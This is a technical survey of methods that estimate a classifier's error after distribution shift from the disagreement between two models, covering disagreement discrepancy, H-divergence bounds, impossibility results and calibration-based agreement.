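# Estimating Distribution Shift from Disagreement Between Two Predictive Models

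## Distribution shift, missing labels and what disagreement can reveal

A classifier is a program that learns from human-labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed number of classes. Distribution shift occurs when later inputs come from a different distribution than those examples. The classifier's error rate on the old data is then a poor guide to its error rate on the new data, and measuring the new error rate requires labels that are usually unavailable. One family of methods uses a second model instead of labels for the new data. These methods compare how often the two models predict different classes on the old data and on the new data, and treat the change as evidence about how much the shift has raised the classifier's error rate.

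Distribution shift can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) trained classifiers that diagnose plant disease from a photograph of a leaf, which a farmer might run on a phone. They trained them on PlantVillage, a collection of about 54,000 images taken mostly under controlled conditions against plain backgrounds. Their most accurate network, MobileNetV2, classified 99.77% of the held-out PlantVillage photographs correctly, but only 28.57% of those in PlantDoc, which were taken in natural surroundings. The PlantDoc test set held only 252 images, so the 95% interval around the second figure runs from 23.3% to 34.4%, but the model would be unusable even at the top of that range. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop with a different network. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false diagnoses,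 fell from 98.91% on PlantVillage to 11.46% on PlantDoc.

Ho-Lam and Nguyen also looked at which parts of each image most influenced the prediction. In the field photographs they displayed, more than 80% of that influence came from the background, even for some leaves that the model correctly classified as healthy.

They could measure the drop because someone had already labelled the field photographs. An app in use receives photographs without labels. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) explain that labels can be missing after deployment because labelling requires money or expert time, or because the outcome hasn't happened yet. For example, if a hospital model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, nobody can score the prediction today. They also point out that some shifts do no harm, so detecting a change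 in the inputs isn't enough to tell whether the model has got worse.

### The basic quantities

The reference model $h$ is the fixed model whose reliability is in question. It was trained on the source distribution $S$ and is now applied to the target distribution $T$. There are $K$ classes, and the true labelling function $y^*$ gives the correct class for every input.

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes between $S$ and $T$ while the correct label for each input stays the same. For example, a leaf with early blight has early blight in both the laboratory and the field, but the mix of photographs differs. Using one function $y^*$ for both distributions makes this assumption. Most of the theory of disagreement uses this simplification, although *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls it an oversimplification because the label for a given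 input may be random (two pathologists might label the same blurry photograph differently).

A typical classifier computes a vector of $K$ raw scores, the logits $s_1, \dots, s_K$. The argmax rule predicts the class with the largest score; Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, break ties in favour of the lowest-numbered class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

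$$\sigma(s)_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose a model gives a leaf logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "healthy", "early blight" and "late blight". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the argmax rule predicts "healthy". Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the rule picks the same class from the logits as from the probabilities.

Two losses can be used to score such a prediction against a class $y$. The zero-one loss is 1 if the predicted class differs from $y$ and 0 if it matches, and its average over many inputs is the error rate. Cross-entropy is $-\log \sigma(s)_y$, the negative logarithm of the model's probability for $y$. For the leaf above, cross-entropy is 0.41 if the correct class is "healthy" and 2.41 if it is "late blight".

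Now take a second model $f$. The disagreement rate on a distribution $D$ is the share of inputs on which the two models predict different classes:

$$\epsilon_D(h, f) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[h(x) \neq f(x)\right].$$

Anyone with both models and some unlabelled inputs can estimate the disagreement rate. Replacing $f$ with $y^*$ in the same formula gives the error rate of $h$, written $\epsilon_D(h)$, which is therefore the disagreement rate between $h$ and the truth.

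Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, named the quantity on which most of the later work rests. The disagreement discrepancy is the disagreement rate on the target minus the disagreement rate on the source:

$$\Delta(h, f) = \epsilon_T(h, f) - \epsilon_S(h, f).$$

If two models disagree on 40 of 1,000 source inputs and on 230 of 1,000 target inputs, the discrepancy is 0.23 − 0.04 = 0.19. Swapping $h$ and $f$ leaves it unchanged, but swapping $S$ and $T$ reverses its sign, so 230 disagreements on the source and 40 on the target give −0.19. The sign shows whether the models disagree more or less often on the target than on the source, and taking the absolute value would remove this information. Two models can have a discrepancy of zero and still disagree, for example on 230 of the 1,000 inputs in each sample.

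Marchant and colleagues use a slightly more general version, $\alpha\,\epsilon_T(h,f) - \epsilon_S(h,f)$, where $\alpha > 0$ weights the target term. Here $\alpha$ is 1 unless a method needs another value.

### From discrepancy to error

The link between discrepancy and error takes one line. Add and subtract the source error:

$$\epsilon_T(h) = \epsilon_S(h) + \left[\epsilon_T(h) - \epsilon_S(h)\right] = \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h, y^*).$$

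The target error equals the source error plus the discrepancy between the model and the truth. For the leaf classifier, 0.23% plus 71.20 percentage points gives 71.43%. This equation holds by definition for any classifier and any pair of distributions. It is useful because it separates the source error $\epsilon_S(h)$, which people can measure on held-out labelled source data, from the discrepancy $\Delta(h, y^*)$, which they cannot measure without the correct labels on $T$, which are missing.

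Every method in this family therefore substitutes another model $f$ for $y^*$ and uses $\epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h, f)$. For a reference model with 5% source error and the discrepancy of 0.19 from above, this gives 24%. This value is off by exactly $\Delta(h, f) - \Delta(h, y^*)$, so its accuracy depends on the choice of $f$, and the right choice depends on how the value will be used.

Estimating the error requires an $f$ for which $\Delta(h, f)$ is close to $\Delta(h, y^*)$, and one can train another model in the ordinary way for this. An upper bound on the error requires $\Delta(h, f)$ to be at least as large as $\Delta(h, y^*)$. One way to aim for this is to train a critic, a model that agrees with $h$ on source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on target data. The critic is chosen from a hypothesis class, the set of models allowed, such as all linear functions of a network's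 outputs. The last use, raising an alarm, requires only knowing whether disagreement on the new inputs exceeds what chance would produce on source inputs.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a new version of the substitution, replacing the single $f$ with a class of candidates. For every $f$ in the class, it requires $\epsilon_T(h, f)$ to be at most the source error of $f$ plus a small margin. If one candidate is accurate on both distributions, $h$ must be fairly accurate on the target as well.

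### When both models make the same mistake

If $h$ and $f$ predict different classes for an input, at least one of them is wrong, but if they predict the same class, they may both be right or both have made the same mistake. We can therefore infer very little about error from the disagreement rate alone. Suppose again that the models differ on 230 of 1,000 target inputs. The error of $h$ could be anything from 0% to 100%. It is 0% if $h$ is right on every input and $f$ is wrong on those 230, and 100% if $h$ is wrong on every input and $f$ makes the same mistake on the other 770.

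In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often 15 open-weight language models made the same mistakes when judging fixed claims as true or false. In their example, one model wrongly accepts 10% of the false claims and another wrongly accepts 5%. Both models would accept 0.5% of the false claims if their mistakes were independent, and 5% if their mistakes overlapped fully. In the worst case they measured, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

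Choosing models from different developers' families did not help much. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, it cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues studied true-or-false claims, not leaf photographs, and did not study a shift from $S$ to $T$, but the same concern applies. Two leaf classifiers that had both learned to rely on plain backgrounds could fail together in the field, and their discrepancy would stay small while their errors rose sharply. Subtracting the source disagreement does not correct for shared mistakes that appear only on the target.

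### Two labellings that fit the same data

Choosing a better second model cannot remove this problem in general, because the available data do not determine the answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example that uses evenly spaced points on the line from 0 to 1. The source distribution is uniform over the odd-numbered points, which all have label 0, and the target distribution is uniform over the even-numbered points. Two possible true labellings, $g$ and $g'$, both give label 0 to every source point, but $g$ gives 1 to every target point and $g'$ gives 0.

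Let $h$ be the model that always predicts 0. Its source error is 0%, and its target error is 0% if $g'$ is the truth and 100% if $g$ is. The labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only this data must give the same estimate in both. That estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points in at least one case. A second model doesn't help, because it could only be trained on the same data.

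Assuming covariate shift does not rule this out, because the assumption holds under either labelling. No point occurs in both distributions, so no point changes its label between them. Requiring the two distributions to be close does not rule it out either. As the interleaved source and target points are spaced more finely, any interval of the line comes to have nearly the same probability under both distributions.

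Ben-David and colleagues asked whether a learner could find a good classifier for the target. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved the matching result for estimating error. If $h$ may be any classifier, its target error is identifiable only when the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave a single possibility for the target labels. The proof supposes that two possibilities remain and builds a classifier that, wherever they differ, predicts a class that is less likely under the first than under the second. The classifier's error is therefore strictly higher under the first, and the data do not determine which error is the real one.

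There is an escape when the distributions overlap. If every input that can occur under $T$ can also occur under $S$, covariate shift does pin down the target labels, and one can compute the target error by reweighting source mistakes:

$$\epsilon_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x) \neq y^*(x)\}\right],$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the densities of the two distributions. The weight is the inverse of a quantity that matters later, the density ratio $r(x) = p_S(x) / (\alpha\, p_T(x))$, taken at $\alpha = 1$. The ratio says how common an input is under the source relative to the weighted target.

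Overlap between the two distributions helps less than it seems to. Ben-David and colleagues note that one could give every point in their example a tiny probability under both distributions. The distributions would then formally overlap, but the difficulty would remain because a sample of realistic size would almost never contain the rare points. A laboratory collection with hardly any cluttered backgrounds has much the same problem.

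Assuming covariate shift is also a guess. Garg and colleagues compare it with label shift, in which classes become more or less common but each class looks the same. They construct a case where the same labelled source data and target inputs fit both types of shift, but each type implies a different error. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes unchanged labels as the common assumption among methods for estimating performance. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that the type of shift is generally hard or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

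So some assumption is needed, and it is better to know which one. Rosenfeld and Garg observe that anyone who trusts a method because it did well in past experiments is implicitly assuming that whatever made it work will also hold for the next shift. They also give a reason for optimism, which is that $y^*$ was not chosen to make $h$ fail. If it had been, models would score 0% after a shift, but even the leaf classifier scored 28.57% with 38 classes.

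### Why the count needs a stand-in

Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can't train a critic to disagree by directly maximizing the number of disagreements. It works by computing how the objective would change with a tiny change in each parameter, then moving every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the objective. In the earlier example of the leaf with logits 2, 1 and 0, suppose these are the critic's scores and the reference model also predicts "healthy". If the critic's score for "early blight" rises from 1 to 1.1, the critic still predicts "healthy", so the number of disagreements stays the same. It changes only when that score passes 2, and then it jumps by one. Because the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, gradient descent can't determine which way to move the parameters.

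The same nudge, however, raises cross-entropy from 0.41 to 0.43, which gives the training procedure a signal that the critic has moved slightly towards disagreement. This is why people train ordinary classifiers on cross-entropy even though, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* notes, they judge the result by accuracy.

A differentiable loss that stands in for a count is a surrogate loss. For the discrepancy it has two parts. An agreement loss $\ell_{\text{agr}}$ applies to source inputs and is low when the critic matches $h$; a disagreement loss $\ell_{\text{dis}}$ applies to target inputs and is low when the critic departs from $h$. In the general form that Marchant and colleagues give, training minimises

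$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\left[\ell_{\text{agr}}(h(x), f(x))\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\left[\ell_{\text{dis}}(h(x), f(x))\right],$$

where $f(x)$ now stands for the critic's logits. Minimising this sum is supposed to maximise the discrepancy. Cross-entropy is the usual agreement loss. For disagreement there is no such consensus, partly because with more than two classes there are $K - 1$ different ways to disagree and no single class for the critic to aim at.

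A surrogate can also rank two critics in the wrong order. Take two source inputs and two classes. One critic gives the reference model's class a probability of 0.51 on both inputs, so it agrees with $h$ twice, with an average cross-entropy of 0.67. Another gives that class 0.99 on one input and 0.45 on the other. It disagrees with $h$ once, but its average cross-entropy is 0.40, so training would select it. Whether such reversals disappear once a critic is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible surrogate loss depends on the pair of losses used.

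## The largest disagreement between any two models in a class

The oldest error bound in this family uses the largest discrepancy between any two models in the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, so it doesn't require choosing a single second model $f$. If some model in the class is close to the truth, $\Delta(h, y^*)$ can't be much larger than this largest discrepancy. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a first version in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) and gave a fuller treatment in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009). Both papers are about domain adaptation, the use of labelled source data to train a model that will work on the target. Their theory covers binary classification, with labels 0 and 1.

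### Measuring a shift with the models themselves

A common way to compare two distributions is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that $S$ and $T$ assign to any set of inputs. It can't be estimated reliably from samples. Two batches of photographs from the same camera will have no photograph in common, so the set containing exactly the first batch includes all of one sample and none of the other. Total variation also counts differences that don't affect any model in the class.

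Ben-David and colleagues therefore look only at sets that the models can pick out, an idea from earlier work by Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) on detecting change in data streams. The $\mathcal{H}$-divergence uses the inputs that a single model assigns to class 1:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_{x \sim S}[f(x)=1] - \Pr_{x \sim T}[f(x)=1] \right|.$$

Here "sup" is the largest value over the class, or the limit that the values approach. The $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence uses the inputs on which two models disagree:

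$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{f, f' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \epsilon_S(f,f') - \epsilon_T(f,f') \right|.$$

The triangle in the name $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ denotes the symmetric difference of two sets, not the discrepancy $\Delta(h,f)$. Half the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence is the largest absolute value of $\Delta(f,f')$ over all pairs of models in the class. Because of the factor of 2, both divergences range from 0 to 2, and their halves range from 0 to 1.

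Suppose each input is a single number and each model is a threshold, predicting 1 at or above some value and 0 below it. Source inputs are spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and target inputs over the interval from 1 to 2. A threshold at 1 assigns half the source and all of the target to class 1. No threshold gives a larger difference between the two fractions, so half the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence is 0.5. Thresholds at 1 and 2 disagree on all of the target and none of the source, so half the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence is 1.

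### The bound and its proof

Let $f^*$ be the model in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest combined error on the two distributions, and let $\lambda = \epsilon_S(f^*) + \epsilon_T(f^*)$ be that combined error. Then every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality for disagreement. If models $a$ and $c$ predict different classes for an input, any third model $b$ must differ from at least one of them. Averaging over inputs gives $\epsilon_D(a,c) \le \epsilon_D(a,b) + \epsilon_D(b,c)$ for every distribution $D$. The same holds when one of the three is the true labelling, so:

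$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon_T(h) &\le \epsilon_T(f^*) + \epsilon_T(h,f^*) \\
&= \epsilon_T(f^*) + \epsilon_S(h,f^*) + \Delta(h,f^*) \\
&\le \epsilon_T(f^*) + \epsilon_S(h,f^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) \\
&\le \epsilon_T(f^*) + \epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(f^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the triangle inequality on the target to bound the error of $h$ by its disagreement with $f^*$ plus the error of $f^*$. The second adds and subtracts the source disagreement between $h$ and $f^*$. The third replaces the discrepancy for $h$ and $f^*$ with the largest discrepancy over all pairs, because $f^*$ is unknown. The last line uses the triangle inequality again, on the source, and the source and target errors of $f^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

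In the threshold example, let the true labelling switch from 0 to 1 at the input 1, and let $h$ switch at the input 2. Then $h$ is right on every source input and wrong on every target input. The true labelling is itself a threshold, so $\lambda = 0$, and the bound is 0 + 1 + 0, or 100%, which equals the target error. With half the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence as the middle term, the result would be 50%, which is too low.

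The 2006 theorem used the full $\mathcal{H}$-divergence rather than half of it. Its proof assumes that a single model in the class can pick out the region where $h$ and $f^*$ disagree, which isn't true in general. In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2007), Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues replaced the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence with the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence and called this "a small correction".

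### Estimating the divergence by telling source from target

One can estimate the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence without any class labels. Take equally many inputs from each distribution, mark the source inputs 0 and the target inputs 1, and train a classifier $g$ from $\mathcal{H}$ to tell them apart. Its error on this task is

$$\text{err}(g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr_S[g(x)=1] + \Pr_T[g(x)=0]\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \left(\Pr_T[g(x)=1] - \Pr_S[g(x)=1]\right)\right).$$

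The difference in probabilities is therefore $1 - 2\,\text{err}(g)$. If the class contains the reverse of each of its models, the best separator gives $d_{\mathcal{H}} = 2(1 - 2\,\text{err}(g))$. An error of 50%, no better than guessing, gives a divergence of 0, and an error of 10% gives 1.6. For the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence, the separator must come from a richer class, in which each classifier outputs 1 where a particular pair of models in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree.

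In practice the estimate tends to be too small. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so people train one on a surrogate loss and may miss the best separator. Ben-David and colleagues also replaced the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence with the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence, which is no larger for their linear models. Both substitutions can lower the estimate, but a valid bound needs an estimate at least as large as the true divergence.

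The estimate is still useful for comparing shifts. Blitzer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated distance from clothing was 0.78 for books, 0.715 for DVDs, 0.447 for electronics and 0.336 for kitchen appliances. Classifiers trained on more distant sources had higher error on clothing.

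A low divergence doesn't guarantee a low error. In 2006 Ben-David and colleagues trained a tagger to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text and applied it to biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the estimated divergence between the two kinds of text was 1.796, and the tagger mislabelled 25.3% of the words in the abstracts. They also tried two ways of compressing the features. One, designed to match up features that play similar roles in the two kinds of text, cut the divergence to 0.211 and the error to 21.6%. The other, a random projection, cut the divergence almost as far, to 0.223, but raised the error to 56.1% because it obscured the differences between nouns and verbs as well as those between the two kinds of text.

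### A version for other losses

Counting disagreements makes little sense when models predict quantities. Two temperature forecasts of 20.1 and 20.2 degrees would disagree just as much as forecasts of 20 and 40. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, therefore replaced the count with any loss $L$ between two predictions. Writing $L_D(f,f')$ for its average over a distribution $D$, they define the discrepancy distance as

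$$\text{disc}_L(S,T) = \max_{f,f' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| L_S(f,f') - L_T(f,f') \right|.$$

For the zero-one loss this is exactly half the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence. Their bound also arranges the other terms differently. Let $f_S$ and $f_T$ be the best models in the class on the source and on the target. If $L$ is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, then

$$L_T(h,y^*) \le L_T(f_T,y^*) + L_S(h,f_S) + L_S(f_S,f_T) + \text{disc}_L(S,T).$$

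Absolute difference satisfies the triangle inequality, but squared difference doesn't. The squared difference between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared differences between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. Mansour and colleagues handle squared loss with separate results for particular learning algorithms.

Neither bound is always tighter. In the extreme case where the class contains only $h$, which has 10% error on both distributions, Mansour and colleagues' bound is 10%, while Ben-David and colleagues' is 30% because it counts the same error three times. But Mansour and colleagues' bound includes the target error of $f_T$, which nobody can measure without target labels.

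Mansour and colleagues also improved training by reweighting the source examples to minimize the discrepancy. Reweighting can't help in regions with no source examples. If 30% of the target inputs lie in such a region and two models disagree on exactly those inputs, the discrepancy stays at 0.3 or more. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina later got better experimental results in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy* (2014), using a method that isn't limited to one fixed set of weights.

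### When the bound is 100% for every model

Rosenfeld and Garg show how uninformative these divergences can be, using a task in which linear classifiers separate circles from squares. A simplified version with four equal clusters has the same properties. In the source data, the circles are at (−1, 0) and the squares are at (1, 0). The target inputs, whose shapes are unknown, are at (−1, 2) and (1, 2). The class contains every classifier whose boundary is one straight line and every classifier that predicts the same shape everywhere.

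A horizontal line at height 1 separates source from target perfectly, so half the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence is 1. One model in the class predicts "square" above that line and "circle" below it, and another always predicts "circle". They agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so half the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence is also 1. (Rosenfeld and Garg leave out the factor of 2 and give 1 as the maximum of both divergences.) The bound on error is then at least 100% for every model in the class, so it is uninformative.

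But some of these models could be wrong on much more of the target than others. Suppose $h$ uses the vertical line halfway between the source clusters, with circles on the left and squares on the right. It could be wrong on the whole target only if the upper left cluster were squares and the upper right cluster were circles. No straight line can produce both that labelling and the source labels. A linear critic can reach a discrepancy with $h$ of at most 0.5, by agreeing with it on the source and disagreeing on one target cluster.

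Suppose $h$ uses a slanted line instead, with only the lower left cluster on the "circle" side. A critic that predicts "square" only for the lower right cluster agrees with this $h$ on the whole source and disagrees on the whole target, so the discrepancy is 1. A bound of 100% is reasonable here, because $h$ would get every target point wrong if the true labelling were as simple as this critic and matched it.

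The bound doesn't distinguish these two cases because it searches over all pairs of models. The pair that produced the maximum above doesn't include either version of $h$, and both of its models get half the source inputs wrong, so they are little help in predicting how $h$ will do. The search also takes a lot of computation. A class of 1,000 models has 499,500 pairs, only 999 of which include $h$, and Blitzer and colleagues call the divergence computationally intractable for realistic classes.

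The bound is also loose because it holds for every model in the class at once. When people estimate the divergence from $m$ unlabelled inputs per distribution, they must allow for the chance that some pair among all of them looks unusually similar on the two samples. Ben-David and colleagues do this by adding

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Their linear review classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each distribution and $\delta = 0.05$, this term alone is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 98 million reviews from each. By contrast, 5,000 inputs are enough to estimate the disagreement rate of two models chosen in advance to within about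 1.4 percentage points.

Even with unlimited data and computing power, $\lambda$ would remain unknown, because it includes an error on the target. In the four-cluster example, $\lambda$ is 0 if a straight line gives the true labels, but 0.5 if the target labels are the crossed ones that no line can produce. It can vary even more in the earlier example of interleaved source and target points on a line. With thresholds as the class and finely spaced points, $\lambda$ is 0 under one labelling and about 1 under the other. The divergence is close to 0 under both, so all the uncertainty about the target error is in $\lambda$.

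Ben-David and colleagues left $\lambda$ out of their experiments because they judged it negligible for product reviews. They point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate $\lambda$ wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. Later theory mostly kept a term of this kind. Most of the bounds listed in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain a term that cannot be estimated.

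### Training two classifiers to disagree

*Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) turned the search over pairs into a training method. The method considers only pairs in which both models classify the source well. Such models rarely disagree on the source, so their discrepancy is roughly their disagreement on the target.

Their network has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and two classifiers that read those numbers. Training repeats three steps:

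1. Train all three parts to classify the labelled source images.
2. Hold the feature extractor fixed, and train the two classifiers to differ as much as possible on target images while still classifying source images correctly.
3. Hold the classifiers fixed, and change the feature extractor so that they differ as little as possible on target images.

The difference between the two classifiers in steps 2 and 3 is the average gap between their probabilities, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} |p_c - p'_c|$. If one classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the gap is 0.7. Step 2 finds target images whose class isn't determined by the source labels, and step 3 moves their features towards regions where the source labels determine the class.

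The method worked well for adapting a model from computer-rendered objects (the source) to real photographs (the target). Accuracy averaged over 12 categories rose from 52.4% without adaptation to 71.9%. A rival method, which trains features to fool a classifier that separates source from target, reached 57.4%.

Saito and colleagues wrongly state that the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence is always at least as large as the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence. In the threshold example above, the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence is only half as large. Their algorithm doesn't depend on this claim.

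Most of the follow-up work was also about adaptation. *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018) related the method to its own version of training against a source-versus-target classifier, and *Multiple Classifiers Based Adversarial Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Yang, Kim and Wang, 2021) extended it to more than two classifiers. The method has two drawbacks for estimating error. It changes the model, so it can't assess one already in use. Also, after step 3 the classifiers agree on the target because they were trained to, and both can still be wrong.

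### Comparing one model with domain-invariant models

Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, did hold $h$ fixed. They compare it with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of "check models", each of which must have low source error and must compute features whose distribution is nearly the same on source and target. Their estimate of the target error of $h$ is its largest disagreement on the target with any check model. The triangle inequality gives

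$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \sup_{f \in \mathcal{P}} \epsilon_T(h,f) + \inf_{f \in \mathcal{P}} \epsilon_T(f),$$

where "inf" is the smallest value over the set. The estimate is the first term on the right. The second is the target error of the best check model, which plays the part of $\lambda$ and is just as unknown. A companion result says that the estimate is off by at most the target error of the worst check model. If every check model has at most 8% target error, the estimate is within 8 percentage points of the truth, but confirming the 8% would take target labels.

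To find the largest disagreement, Chuang and colleagues first train a check model in the ordinary way for domain-invariant features. They then train it further to disagree with $h$ on target inputs, with a penalty if its source error or the mismatch between its features grows. (The loss they use to reward disagreement later drew criticism.)

The tests of the estimate used ordinary classifiers trained only on source data, with 12 source-target pairs of handwritten and photographed digits and 6 pairs of object images. The table gives the average absolute gap between estimated and true target error, in percentage points. The older bound came out far too high, even though its estimate left out $\lambda$ and searched only models with low source error. The third method adds the drop in the classifier's average confidence to its source error, and its estimates were usually too low.

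| Method | Digits | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues' check models | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| Ben-David and colleagues' bound, without $\lambda$ | 45.0 | 28.1 |
| Drop in average confidence | 40.6 | 10.6 |

These results depend on a good choice of check models. Chuang and colleagues give an example in which a flexible feature extractor matches the source and target features perfectly but pairs each target class with the wrong source class. The resulting model has no source error but misclassifies every target example. In practice, adding layers to the feature extractor had a similar but milder effect. On one pair of digit datasets, the target error rose to 19.8% above its level at the best depth. Including bad check models in the set adds more ways to disagree with $h$, which makes the estimate too high.

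Rosenfeld and Garg object that the method only estimates the error, since nobody can compute the bounds behind it. They add that the method takes a lot of computation and has many settings to tune, so it doesn't scale to modern deep networks. Their own method also keeps $h$ fixed but replaces the domain-invariant check models with a single critic.

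## Disagreement between two models trained in the ordinary way

The easiest way to get a second model is to train the first one again with a different random seed. The new seed changes the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so the resulting network $f$ makes slightly different predictions from $h$, even though it isn't trained to disagree. On new data from the source distribution, the two networks disagree about as often as each of them errs. This rate is surprisingly high, since networks trained on the same examples might be expected to make mostly the same mistakes, and so to disagree much less often than they err.

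### Two runs of the same training

Suppose $h$ and $f$ each have 10% error. They never disagree if they make identical mistakes, and they disagree on 20% of inputs if they never err on the same input. In general, the disagreement rate between two models with the same error rate can be anywhere from zero to twice that error rate, as Jiang and Baek (2022) explain in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*.

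Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found that pairs of networks trained on separate datasets fall near the middle of this range. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result for networks trained on the same data. This makes the method practical because the second network needs no labelled examples of its own. The table gives their results for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

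| What differs between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When the two networks shared their training images, the disagreement rate was about 3 percentage points lower than their error rate. It still tracked small changes in error when Jiang and colleagues varied settings such as the network's width and depth. With only 2,000 training images, the networks' errors were much higher but stayed within about 30% of the disagreement rate.

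### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Nakkiran and Bansal showed that on many inputs the runs disagree more often than they err, and on many others the reverse is true. These differences cancel only in the average over the whole dataset. This rules out the simple explanation that every input is either easy, so that every run gets it right, or so hard that every run guesses at random among the $K$ classes. If that were so, the disagreement rate and the error rate would be equal on each input, at 0 for the easy ones and $(K-1)/K$ for the hard ones.

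Jiang and colleagues traced the cancellation to calibration. Imagine repeating the training many times with different seeds, and let $q_c(x)$ be the share of runs that predict class $c$ for input $x$. This collection of runs is an ensemble, and $q_c(x)$ is its confidence in class $c$. The ensemble is class-wise calibrated on a distribution $D$ if, for every class $c$ and every value $q$,

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[y^*(x) = c \mid q_c(x) = q\right] = q.$$

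For example, among all the leaves that 80% of runs call healthy, 80% must really be healthy. The theorem says that if this holds on $D$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{h,f}\left[\epsilon_D(h,f)\right] = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\epsilon_D(h)\right],$$

where $h$ and $f$ come from independent runs.

To prove it, fix an input $x$. Two runs both predict class $c$ with probability $q_c(x)^2$, so they disagree with probability $1 - \sum_c q_c(x)^2$. A single run errs with probability $1 - q_{y^*(x)}(x)$. The two rates are therefore equal on average if

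$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[q_{y^*(x)}(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{c=1}^{K} q_c(x)^2\Big].$$

The left side is the sum over classes of the average of $q_c(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y^*(x) = c\}$. Calibration means that a fraction $q$ of the inputs with $q_c(x) = q$ belong to class $c$, so these inputs contribute $q \cdot q$ on average. Class $c$ therefore contributes the average of $q_c(x)^2$, and summing over classes gives the right side.

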